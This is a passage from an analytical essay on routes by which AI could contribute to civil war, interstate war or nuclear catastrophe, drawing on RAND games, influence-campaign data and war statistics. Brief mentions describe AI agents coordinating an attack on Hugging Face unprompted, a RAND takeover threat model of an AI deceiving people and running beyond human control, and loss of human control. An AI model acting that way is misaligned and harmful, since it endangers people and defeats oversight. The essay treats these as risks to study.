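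Games are good at exposing such gaps. CNA's *What Extraordinary Games Are Actually About* lists finding unknown problems and testing decisions safely among their uses. But these games provide no evidence about how likely a Chinese attack is, because RAND wrote the attack into the scenario. Rich Girven, another author, calls the whole policy field "still largely speculative". The players also concluded that Chinese messages worked because the audience already distrusted the government and AI firms. That may be true, but the games couldn't test it because they had no real audience.

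RAND has also studied the opposite order of events. In an example from RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026), China moves to invade Taiwan and the United States intervenes. Hackers then target American banks, the ports are disrupted, and the electric grid comes under attack. China might be trying to stop the intervention or only to distract Washington. In *Wargaming the Home Front*, RAND expects China and Russia to use such attacks to slow mobilisation and weaken the public's will to fight abroad. This is more plausible than the Societal Warfare scenario, because a country already fighting the United States has much less to lose if Washington identifies it as the attacker.

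### Influence campaigns that used AI

China seems to have tried the first step of RAND's scenario. In June 2026 OpenAI reported disrupting two covert networks linked to China. According to Mint's *Are Chinese bots influencing US citizens?*, they had used ChatGPT to write about tariffs and AI's energy use. One network posed as Americans on X and blamed data centres for high electricity bills. Novaknown's *China-Linked Bots Didn't Create America's Data-Center Revolt* (2026) notes that OpenAI found no evidence that the network had reached many people outside its own accounts or changed public opinion.

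X then announced in late August that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. About 200 of them were posting about data centres, though the headline of The Western Journal's *X Caught a 200K-Account Chinese Bot Farm Pushing Panic* (2026) suggests that all of them were.

Even a failed foreign campaign can do harm if it gives a government an excuse to treat its own citizens as foreign agents. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49 percent of Americans in March to 61 percent in a survey that ended in July. Novaknown points out that the rise came before X's announcement, but the accounts could have been active for months by then. The campaigns' tiny audience is a better reason to doubt that they caused the rise. Politicians have still taken up the idea of foreign involvement. The House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI in June for a briefing on foreign campaigns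 against data centres, and Donald Trump wrote in August that China "could not be happier" with the movement.

Russia has reached more people. On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a new account on X posted videos falsely accusing the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Researchers attributed them to a Russian group they call Storm-1516. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that fifteen suspected bots shared the claim at once, and about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. Other accounts then pushed it at politicians and journalists. One video had about 857,000 views within a day. Texas has more than 18 million registered voters, so even if each view had come from a different one, the video would have reached less than 5 percent of them.

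Google's and Microsoft's chatbots later repeated claims from the video, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Someone who would distrust an anonymous post may believe the same claim from a chatbot, though nobody has measured how many voters did.

Counting fake accounts can exaggerate their influence. The monitoring company Cyabra examined about 274,000 posts on six midterm races and judged that roughly one in nine showed signs of fake activity. But real users received 99.8 percent of the views on X, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026). If one in nine posts on X was also fake, a genuine post got on average about 60 times as many views as a fake one. Cyabra did not establish where the networks came from and found no evidence that they changed any votes.

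American campaigns use AI on a much larger scale than foreign operators do. The Wesleyan Media Project identified 220 AI-generated political advertisements in the 2026 midterms. They were worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 campaign (The Standard, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?*, 2026). Foreign operators therefore compete for attention with Americans who have more money and know the voters better.

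The best measurement of a foreign campaign's effect is of one that predates generative AI. In 2023 Gregory Eady and colleagues matched surveys of about 1,500 Americans with the Russian posts that had appeared in their Twitter feeds before the 2016 election. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and most of those who saw many posts were already strong Republicans. Exposure had no measurable relationship with changes in respondents' opinions, polarisation or votes. A sample of that size could miss a small effect, which might matter in a close election but would be very unlikely to start an insurrection.

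Generative AI has so far made propaganda easier to produce but not clearly more convincing. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American newspaper. After the site adopted OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2023, it published more articles on more subjects, and readers found them about as persuasive as its earlier articles.

Foreign operators can occasionally get people onto the streets. In May 2016 Russians running two Facebook pages called opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and a few dozen people turned up on both sides. Foreign operators can also pay for violence. In March 2024 men working for Russia's Wagner group burned a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine, and that July parcels caught fire at DHL depots in Leipzig and Birmingham. Western officials blamed the parcel fires on Russian military intelligence. The sabotage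 did not depend on public anger, and it did not lead to war between Russia and NATO.

### Swarms of AI accounts

Some researchers think past campaigns are a poor guide to future ones. Daniel Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned in *Science* in January 2026 of "swarms" of AI agents that each keep a consistent personality and remember earlier conversations. The agents would join online communities, learn which messages work and share what they learn with each other. Enough of them could make a fringe opinion look like the view of a whole neighbourhood. They would also be hard to find, because companies such as Cyabra look for accounts that post at the same moment or repeat the same talking points, and the agents could avoid both.

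AI seems to have the skills a swarm would need. It has changed people's opinions in conversation, at least for a while, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face though nobody had told them to. But the *Science* article is a warning about what swarms could do, and researchers have not yet measured a swarm changing a real country's politics.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the main sceptical argument in 2023. They wrote that false stories were already plentiful and that most people rarely see them because few go looking for them, so making a thousand times more would change little if demand stayed the same. This is convincing for fake news articles, which people can ignore, but less so for a friendly stranger in a local Facebook group who talks about football for six months before mentioning politics. The low view counts for fake accounts also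 cover only the accounts that somebody caught.

### Starting a war to escape trouble at home

Domestic unrest caused by AI could also lead a state to attack another. In a diversionary war, a leader in trouble at home fights another country so that citizens will rally behind him or blame foreigners for their problems. If victory would keep him in power and defeat would remove him, a leader with only a 20 percent chance of staying in power in peacetime gains from any war that he has more than a 20 percent chance of winning, however badly it might turn out for the country. A leader with an 80 percent chance of staying in power would need odds better than 80 percent. Fearon's model excludes leaders who go to war to stay in power.

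Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982, three days after large protests in Buenos Aires. The invasion is the usual example of domestic unrest leading to foreign attack, but the military government had begun planning it months earlier, so the protests can't have been the original reason. About 900 people died, slightly fewer than the usual definition of an interstate war requires. Argentina lost, and its president, General Galtieri, fell from power within days.

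Statistical studies give the theory mixed support. Charles Ostrom and Brian Job found in 1986 that domestic politics helped predict when American presidents used military force, though most of these uses were displays of strength well short of war. Brett Ashley Leeds and David Davis (1997) found no consistent link between domestic weakness and starting disputes in 18 rich democracies. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans (2003) found that leaders in more danger of losing office were less likely to start a crisis. They may have feared that after a defeat they would lose their freedom or their lives as well as their jobs.

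Studies have found weak evidence that leaders use foreign conflict to distract from trouble at home, but some leaders may still want to. Rivals can see when a government is desperate and may avoid giving it an excuse. Sara Mitchell and Brandon Prins (2004) found more support for the theory among long-standing rivals, which always have disputes they can escalate. Among these rivals, high inflation was associated with more use of force. The United States and China would count as long-standing rivals.

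China's record is mostly evidence against the idea that domestic unrest leads governments to attack other countries. Taylor Fravel showed in 2005 that China's leaders had compromised in 17 of 23 territorial disputes since 1949, often when they faced unrest at home and wanted their neighbours' help. One possible exception came in March 1969, after the chaos of the Cultural Revolution, when Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet border patrol. Some historians think Mao wanted a foreign enemy to unite the country. Choosing the Soviet Union was risky because it had far more nuclear weapons than China.

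Burdette and his co-authors include societal upheaval among their six routes to war but doubt that it would directly cause a major war. In RAND's summary, they give the same reasons as for the other five routes, including nuclear deterrence. Deterrence is especially relevant here because a leader who needs a popular victory will prefer a weak opponent to one that can destroy his capital. AI-driven unemployment would therefore be more likely to encourage an attack on a small neighbour than a war between great powers. Leaders can also blame foreigners without fighting them, as Trump did over data centres.

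### Revolutions and civil wars that spread

Once unrest becomes a revolution or a civil war, the danger of conflict with other states is much clearer. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, Idean Salehyan and Kenneth Schultz (2008) found that states with civil wars were substantially more likely to have militarised disputes with other states. Most of the extra disputes were about the civil war, such as when a neighbour armed the rebels or the government chased them across a border. Disputes over unrelated matters, which a leader looking for a diversion might have started, explained much less of the increase. However, a militarised dispute can be as minor as a threat or a border shooting, and most never become wars.

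Revolutions create a further danger because they make a country's strength hard to judge. Stephen Walt argued in *Revolution and War* (1996) that neighbours often see a revolutionary state as both weak and threatening. They think its disordered army would be easy to defeat, and they fear that its ideas might spread if they wait. The revolutionaries may expect foreign populations to rise up and join them. If both sides are confident of winning, there may be no settlement that both would accept. Jeff Colgan (2013) found that leaders who came to power through revolutions were more likely to start international conflicts.

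The Iran-Iraq War followed Walt's pattern closely. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new rulers purged the army and called on Iraqis to overthrow Saddam Hussein. He invaded Iran in September 1980, expecting a quick victory. The war lasted eight years and killed hundreds of thousands of people.

Russia treated a domestic uprising in Ukraine as an attack by its rivals. Protesters drove President Viktor Yanukovych from power in February 2014. Vladimir Putin called it a Western-backed coup, and within days Russian troops without insignia were seizing Crimea. Russia then armed separatists in eastern Ukraine and joined the fighting there, and in 2022 it invaded the rest of the country. A government that overestimated the power of AI propaganda could make a similar mistake about protests at home, and retaliate against a foreign state whose only involvement was a few hundred posts that people ignored.

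Upheaval in a nuclear state does not always lead to foreign attack. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, no foreign army tried to take advantage, and the United States paid to help secure the nuclear weapons. However, the collapse was mostly peaceful, and other states did not face a civil war in which they had to guess which side controlled the missiles.

The evidence that revolutions and civil wars lead to conflict between states is stronger than the evidence for diversionary war or for the idea that foreign propaganda can cause an uprising. Rich countries very rarely have revolutions or civil wars, so if AI causes an interstate war in this way, it is most likely to happen in a weak state such as Sudan, where a civil war is already under way and foreign governments have chosen sides.

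## Civil and interstate war compared by likelihood and deaths

Most armed conflicts are rebellions inside countries, many of them in weak states like Sudan. Of the 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, 57 were between a government and a rebel group, and only eight were between states. But one of those eight, the war between Russia and Ukraine, caused about 62 percent of the year's battle deaths, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). Whether interstate war is the greater danger depends on which deaths and years are compared.

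### Conflicts and deaths in 2025

The 65 conflicts in 2025 were the most in any year since the data begin in 1946, up from 61 in 2024 (ReliefWeb, 2025). Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to four in 2024 and eight in 2025. Besides Russia and Ukraine, *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) lists Israel's conflicts with Iran, in Syria and in Yemen, Pakistan's with India and Afghanistan, Thailand's with Cambodia, and the American and British campaign against Yemen's Houthis. Thirteen of the 65 conflicts caused at least 1,000 battle deaths and so count as wars.

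*Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) puts battle deaths in all 65 conflicts at about 153,000. Ukraine accounts for 94,700 of them, Gaza for 14,400 and Sudan for 12,200. The other 62 conflicts averaged about 500 each.

Battle deaths do not include civilians killed in deliberate attacks. Governments and armed groups killed about 76,500 people this way in 2025, more than five times as many as in 2024. Most of them died in Sudan, where the Rapid Support Forces captured the city of El Fasher in October. Fighting between non-state groups such as drug cartels killed another 14,500 people. Including these deaths raises the year's total to about 244,600 and lowers the Russia-Ukraine war's share from 62 to 39 percent. By this wider measure, violence inside states killed more people than violence between them.

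The comparison also depends on the year and on how wars are classified. In 2022 the deadliest conflict was a civil war between Ethiopia's government and rebels from Tigray, in which more than 100,000 people died in battle. Uppsala counts the war in Gaza as a conflict within a state. Counting it as interstate would raise the interstate share of battle deaths in 2025 from 62 to 71 percent.

Even the totals for battle deaths are provisional. The first published figure for 2024 was about 129,000, but Rustad now ranks 2024 above 2025, which had 153,000. Researchers must have added at least 24,000 deaths to the 2024 total, and they may also raise the total for 2025.

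### The deadliest wars

Even over several decades, whether civil or interstate war looks deadlier depends on when the count starts. Fearon and Laitin count 25 interstate wars between 1945 and 1999, which caused about 3.3 million battle deaths, and 127 civil wars, which killed about 16.2 million people. (The second figure includes civilians who died as a direct result of the fighting, so the two aren't fully comparable.) Their period begins just after the Second World War, which killed 66 million people according to 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*. Starting the count in 1939 makes interstate war roughly four times as deadly as civil war.

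Historians disagree widely about the death tolls of the worst wars. These are common ranges, with rough shares of the world's population at the time:

| War | Type | Deaths | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War, 1939–45 | Interstate | 50–85 million | 2–4% |
| Taiping Rebellion, 1850–64 | Civil | 20–30 million | about 2% |
| First World War, 1914–18 | Interstate | 15–22 million | about 1% |
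| Russian Civil War, 1917–22 | Civil | 7–12 million | about 0.5% |
| Chinese Civil War, 1945–49 | Civil | 1–6 million | 0.04–0.25% |
| Second Congo War, 1998–2003 | Both | 0.2–5.4 million | under 0.1% |

A civil war can be as deadly as a major war between states. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed a larger share of the world's population than the First World War did. Most of its victims died of hunger and disease, as did most victims of the Russian Civil War, when typhus and a famine followed the fighting.

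The range for Congo is so wide because few people there died in battle. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated that 5.4 million more people died between 1998 and 2007 than would have died in peacetime. That number depends on the peacetime death rate, which nobody knew well. Belgian demographers who used other data estimated about 200,000 for a shorter period. The war is also hard to classify as civil or interstate, because Rwanda and Uganda invaded in support of Congolese rebels and several other African states sent troops to defend the government.

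None of these wars killed a tenth of humanity. The census of Tang China recorded about 53 million people in 755, when the general An Lushan began a civil war, and about 17 million in 764. A loss of 36 million would have been around a sixth of the people then alive, but historians attribute much of the fall to the collapse of the census, because by the end of the war the government had lost control of many provinces and could no longer count the people in them.

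### Why a few wars hold most of the deaths

The two world wars dominate any count of war deaths because the sizes of wars are very unevenly distributed. In a 2018 paper, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset examined 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, he found that the share of wars with at least x deaths is roughly proportional to x^−0.53. Since 10^−0.53 is about 0.3, about three in ten wars that reach a given size also reach ten times that size.

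Each tenfold step up in size therefore has 30 percent as many wars but ten times as many deaths per war, which gives it about three times as many deaths in total. Suppose 1,000 wars follow this pattern, each with between 10,000 and 100 million deaths:

| Deaths in each war | Number of wars | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 710 | 3% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 210 | 8% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 62 | 23% |
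| 10 million to 100 million | 18 | 67% |

Half of these interstate wars kill fewer than about 37,000 people, but the average is 850,000. Raising the assumed maximum death toll of a war from 100 million to 1 billion raises the average to 2.5 million but barely changes the median. The average therefore depends mostly on an assumption about wars that have never happened. Because rare, very large wars raise the average so much, almost any period without a world war will make interstate war look less deadly than it is.

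Clauset's pattern may not continue beyond the sizes on record. For civil wars it certainly can't continue past the size of a country's population.

### The chance of a great-power or nuclear war

About two great-power wars have broken out in each of the past five centuries, which suggests a risk of 2 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next 80 years is about 80 percent, and the chance of getting through the 80 years since 1945 without one was only about 20 percent. (If the fighting between China and the United States in Korea counts, the peace began in 1953 and the second figure is 23 percent.)

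Eighty years of peace are moderate evidence that the risk has fallen. Suppose someone thought in 1945 that the yearly risk was equally likely to be 2 percent or 0.2 percent. The chance of 80 years of peace is 20 percent at the first rate and 85 percent at the second. That person should now think the higher rate has about a 19 percent chance of being right, and should expect a yearly risk of about 0.5 percent. Clauset found that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before the data alone could show that large wars had become rarer.

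In an article first published in 2023, 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, or roughly 1.4 percent a year, and considers anything from 10 to 50 percent reasonable for the coming decades. It expects that the next such war would most likely cause fewer than a million casualties. It puts the chance of war directly causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.05 to 2 percent. The top of that range is 40 times the bottom, so the estimate supports little more than the conclusion that the risk is small but worth attention.

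Forecasters have also estimated the risk of nuclear war. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median specialist on nuclear risk gave an 8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 4 percent. In a survey published in 2024, the institute asked about a nuclear war that killed more than 10 million people by 2045. Experts put the chance at 5 percent and superforecasters at 1 percent, or about 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year.

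Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two, and nobody has a record of predicting nuclear wars. Superforecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did reach it by then. If AI raises the risk of nuclear war, their estimates may have left out much of the increase.

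### The chance of an American civil war

Estimates for the United States vary far more. In 2017 *Foreign Policy* asked national security experts how likely a civil war was over the next 10 to 15 years. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with a consensus of about 35 percent. Keith Mines, a former diplomat, put it at 60 percent, but he defined civil war as large-scale violence that rejected political authority and required the National Guard. By that definition, some riots would count as civil wars. In a YouGov poll from August 2022, 43 percent of Americans thought a civil war was at least somewhat likely within a decade, but the question did not define the term.

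Between 1945 and 1999, civil wars began in Western countries at a rate of 0.18 percent per country per year. At that rate, the United States would have a less than 2 percent risk of civil war over ten years. Walter's figure of 4 percent a year for factional partial democracies would make that risk 34 percent. The historical rate is the better starting point, for the reasons already given about poorer countries.

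In the world as a whole, civil war is more likely than interstate war but less deadly. Civil war may not be the more likely of the two for the United States, where its historical rate is well below both the 1.4 percent a year that 80,000 Hours gives for a great-power war and the 0.5 percent from the simple calculation above. An American civil war would be more likely than a great-power war only if the country had already lost much of the protection that rich democracies have had. Most other rich countries have no global military forces, so they might stay out of a great-power war.

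### Domestic and foreign dangers in one survey

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asks experts each year to rate possible conflicts at home and abroad. *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025) reports the latest results, from about 620 officials, academics and other specialists who answered in November 2025. They rated 30 possible events by how likely each was in 2026 and how badly it would affect American interests.

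Survey respondents rated five events as both highly likely and highly damaging: growing political violence and unrest in the United States, a more intense war in Ukraine, renewed fighting in Gaza, more conflict in the West Bank and American strikes in Venezuela. The next group, with an even chance of happening and a high impact, included a severe crisis over Taiwan, armed clashes between Russia and NATO members, and a highly disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack on American infrastructure. Political violence in the United States had been the leading concern in the survey for 2024 but was rated only moderately likely in the survey for 2025.

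These ratings compare how likely each conflict or crisis is to begin, and the resulting number of deaths could vary widely. Political violence might mean a few murders, and a crisis over Taiwan might end without any fighting. The "even chance" rating is also less alarming than it sounds, because the survey offers only three levels of likelihood. An expert who thought that Russia and NATO had a 25 percent chance of clashing would have to rate a clash as either improbable or an even chance.

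The survey's emphasis on American interests also makes it a poor guide to where people will die. Respondents judged an escalation of the war in Sudan the most likely of all 30 events, but it ranked in the second of three tiers because they expected it to have little effect on the United States. Only about 4 percent of the 15,000 people who received the survey replied, and those with the strongest fears may have been more willing to take part.

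### How many people would die in a nuclear war

In 2019 researchers at Princeton University simulated a nuclear war between Russia and NATO in which 34 million people died within a few hours. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated that a larger war between Russia and the United States would kill about 360 million people directly. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, and more than five billion people could starve within two years. In their smallest scenario, a war between India and Pakistan with 100 fairly small bombs, about 27 million people would die directly and 255 million could starve.

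Nearly all of the deaths in the larger estimates come from famine. A famine that large would require a lot of smoke to reach the upper atmosphere, where rain can't wash it out. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a similar war between India and Pakistan and found that much less smoke would get that high. Xia and colleagues also assumed that countries would stop trading food. A war between Russia and the United States would therefore be terrible on any estimate, but it would exceed the 800 million deaths that define a catastrophe only if it led to a very large famine.

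Human extinction would be much harder to bring about. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND examined in 2025 whether AI could cause it through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They considered extinction by nuclear war very unlikely, even if an AI system set off every existing warhead, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. This finding is compatible with a nuclear war that kills most people. They were more worried about pathogens. To cause extinction in any of these three ways, an AI system would need the aim of killing everyone, access to important physical systems, the ability to deceive people and the means to keep running without them. They couldn't rule this out.

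### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a large, rich country has a 0.5 percent chance of civil war each year, and such a war would kill 1 million people. The expected toll is 0.005 × 1 million, or 5,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that the world has a 0.1 percent chance each year of a nuclear war that would kill 500 million. The expected toll is 0.001 × 500 million, or 500,000 deaths a year.

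Over 20 years, the civil war has about a 10 percent chance of happening and the nuclear war about 2 percent, so most likely neither will happen. The nuclear war is less likely but has 100 times the expected deaths. A politician preparing for what will probably happen in the next 20 years therefore has more reason to worry about civil war, while someone trying to prevent as many deaths as possible should worry more about nuclear war.

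Neither of these wars would be a catastrophe as defined here, since 500 million deaths are about 6 percent of humanity. A fixed number of deaths also leaves out the range of possible outcomes. If 90 percent of nuclear wars killed 50 million people and the other 10 percent killed 4.55 billion, the average would still be 500 million, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be 0.01 percent.

The factor of 100 comes partly from comparing one country with the whole world. Civil wars killed about 16.2 million people from 1945 to 1999, or nearly 300,000 a year. That is more than half the expected toll from the hypothetical nuclear war, so it is well within the factor of ten that Kempkey and colleagues use as their threshold for catastrophic risk, while one American civil war falls far outside it.

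For this comparison, AI matters only through the deaths it adds or prevents. Doubling the risk of civil war in the rich country would add 5,000 expected deaths a year, and so would raising the risk of nuclear war from 0.1 to 0.101 percent. No one could measure a change that small, so people who agree about all the evidence on civil war could still disagree about which danger AI worsens more.

### Nuclear weapons in a divided country

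A civil war in a country with nuclear weapons could kill people on a global scale. The closest precedent is the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, when the Soviet Union had roughly 30,000 warheads. On 18 August, officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms trapped him in his holiday home in Crimea and cut off his communications, including the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. The defence minister, who was one of the plotters, and the chief of the general staff had the other two briefcases. The coup collapsed within three days, and nobody tried to use the weapons.

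When the Soviet Union broke up that December, several thousand warheads were in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Moscow kept the launch codes, so these countries could not readily fire the weapons. The smaller battlefield weapons had all gone to Russia by May 1992 and the last strategic warheads by the end of 1996, in return for money, fuel and security promises.

When the Soviet Union broke up, the same military organisation kept guarding its nuclear weapons, and the four republics that had them did not fight each other. The new governments wanted foreign recognition, which the United States and Russia could use in bargaining. In a civil war, the guards might take different sides, and a faction facing defeat would care little about recognition.

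Yevgeny Prigozhin's mutiny in June 2023 came closer to that. On 24 June his Wagner mercenaries occupied the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and an armed column drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow before he called off the mutiny. Wagner's men shot down several Russian aircraft. Reuters reported that some of their vehicles had turned off towards Voronezh-45, a nuclear storage site, and traced them to within about 100 kilometres of it. Ukraine's military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, claimed that they had reached the site and wanted to take small nuclear weapons, but he had an obvious reason to make Russia look unstable. American officials said they could not confirm his claim and had seen no sign that the weapons were at risk.

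Mercenaries who broke into such a site would still have to get past a special guard force, move the weapons and defeat any locks. But they might cause a crisis with another state without firing anything. A foreign government that believed a warhead was missing might send troops to find it or put its own nuclear forces on alert, and either step could frighten whoever was still in charge in Moscow.

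Suppose the civil war in the illustration above has a 1 percent chance of leading to a nuclear war with 500 million deaths. That adds 0.005 × 0.01 × 500 million, or 25,000, expected deaths a year, which is five times the expected deaths from the civil war itself. Much of the case for worrying about civil war in a nuclear-armed country may therefore rest on the small chance that it becomes an international war.

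Other ways a civil war could cause global harm seem slower. The United States grows about a third of the world's maize, and a long civil war there would raise food prices in countries that can barely afford food now. A faction might also capture the most advanced AI models, which would be harder to guard than warheads because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

### Which danger should come first?

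Fearon gives the clearest ranking. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, he goes through five national security problems that RAND researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd associate with AGI. He thinks the first two, sudden "wonder weapons" and a shift in the global balance of power, are too unlikely to justify an arms race or a preventive attack, because he expects nuclear deterrence to survive. He wants more attention for the third, that non-experts will be able to make weapons of mass destruction, and some for the fifth, strategic instability. He offers no considered view on the fourth, AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own.

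He worries more about individuals and small groups than about states. A state that releases a pathogen may infect its own people and invite retaliation. He writes that if everyone learned from AI how to make a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try to release it.

The difficulty of making a weapon in quantity and delivering it has stopped such people before. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists, failed in its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin. It turned to nerve gas and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A pathogen that spread from person to person would remove the problem of delivery, but specialists disagree about whether AI could help design an effective one.

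Fearon's other main concern, mass subversion, would do its damage indirectly. He expects it to make people trust each other less, until their government can no longer get them to act together, even to deal with AI. He doubts that anyone could use AI to make a whole population believe the same thing. He thinks governments might cooperate to restrict pathogens, though monitoring would be hard because the same research has many legitimate uses. He is more pessimistic about cooperation on propaganda.

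Neither of his main concerns is a civil war, though his ranking is sometimes taken to support the view that the danger is internal. A lone attacker with a pathogen has no army and fights no battles, and the disease would cross borders. Heath and Betz do put civil war first. Heath argues that AGI would turn unemployed elites against the government, while Betz's argument rests on ethnic division and falling trust and does not depend on AI. The evidence on rich states described earlier counts against both arguments.

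Brundage, in the same volume as Fearon, focuses on the race between companies and countries. He expects it to make four kinds of crisis more likely: a preemptive war, a "flash war" that automated systems escalate faster than people can stop them, a biological or cyber attack by a state or non-state group, and the loss of human control over an AI system. He therefore agrees with Fearon about terrorism but disagrees about whether great powers would fight. His view also depends more on how quickly AI advances. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If this happens 20 years later than he predicts, governments will have time to adapt, as the Cold War rivals did.

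Hendrycks and colleagues also see the race between states as the main source of instability, but they think threats of sabotage could contain it. They share Fearon's concern about terrorists.

These rankings lead to different policies. Brundage proposes common safety standards. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking the large stocks of chips that the most advanced AI systems need, though he admits that they could not do this for the many smaller systems. Such a treaty might calm a race between the United States and China. It would do much less to stop Fearon's attacker, who might use a slightly older model that anyone could download.

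### Nine routes compared

The nine routes to war or mass violence differ in the kind of evidence behind them, how quickly they could unfold and how many people they might kill. The last column is a rough judgement of the range of deaths if things go wrong, and does not reflect how likely each outcome is.

| Route | How AI would contribute | Main evidence | Speed | Possible deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
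| Attack on a rival's AI programme | A state fears falling behind | Bargaining theory, raids on nuclear sites | Weeks to months | None to billions |
| Disarming strike | Sensors find hidden weapons | Engineering estimates | Years to prepare, minutes to carry out | Thousands to billions |
| Bad advice or an accident | Leaders misread a crisis | Simulated crises, past false alarms | Minutes to days | None to billions |
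| Smaller wars that spread | Faster fighting draws in patrons | Korea, recent wars | Months to years | Thousands to billions |
| Weaker states and divided regimes | Known predictors of civil war get worse | Statistics on past civil wars | Years | Thousands to millions |
| Polarisation | Feeds and chatbots increase hostility | Randomised experiments | Years to decades | Few, unless leaders exploit it |
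| Job loss | Displaced workers and elites revolt | Earlier machines, election results | Years | Few to millions |
| Seizure of power | Machines replace soldiers who might refuse orders | Past coups | Days, once the machines exist | None to tens of millions |
| Unrest and foreign attack together | Rivals exploit or misread unrest | Influence campaigns, past revolutions | Days to years | None to millions |

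Several of these routes involve a commitment problem. A state may fear a rival's AI programme, a general may see robots replacing his troops, and workers may know that their employers will soon not need them. Within a country, courts and elections can sometimes make the stronger side keep its promises, a remedy that states lack in disputes with each other. The remedy fails if the person who gains power from AI also gains control of the courts.

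False beliefs matter in most of the others. A president who trusts a wrong estimate and a citizen who overestimates the other party's violence may each reject a settlement they would otherwise accept. Accurate survey figures can correct the citizen's belief, but a nuclear rival has good reasons to hide its figures.

The evidence is best for the routes from AI to war that could cause the fewest deaths. Researchers can change what someone reads without much risk, so they have run experiments on feeds and chatbots with tens of thousands of people. For nuclear crises, they have simulations, a few false alarms and theory. The number of good studies on a route is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

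When a route to war is slow, governments have time to notice and respond. If graduates lose their careers to AI, employment figures will show it years before anyone could raise an army, and voters can demand help in the meantime. An accident in a nuclear crisis might leave governments ten minutes to respond, but they can prepare beforehand by keeping hotlines staffed and taking missiles off high alert. Those measures cost far less than finding new careers for millions of people.

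The routes to war also depend on very different kinds of AI. If AI stopped improving now, the dangers of a disarming strike and of a ruler with a robot army would largely disappear, but the danger of bad AI advice in a crisis would remain.
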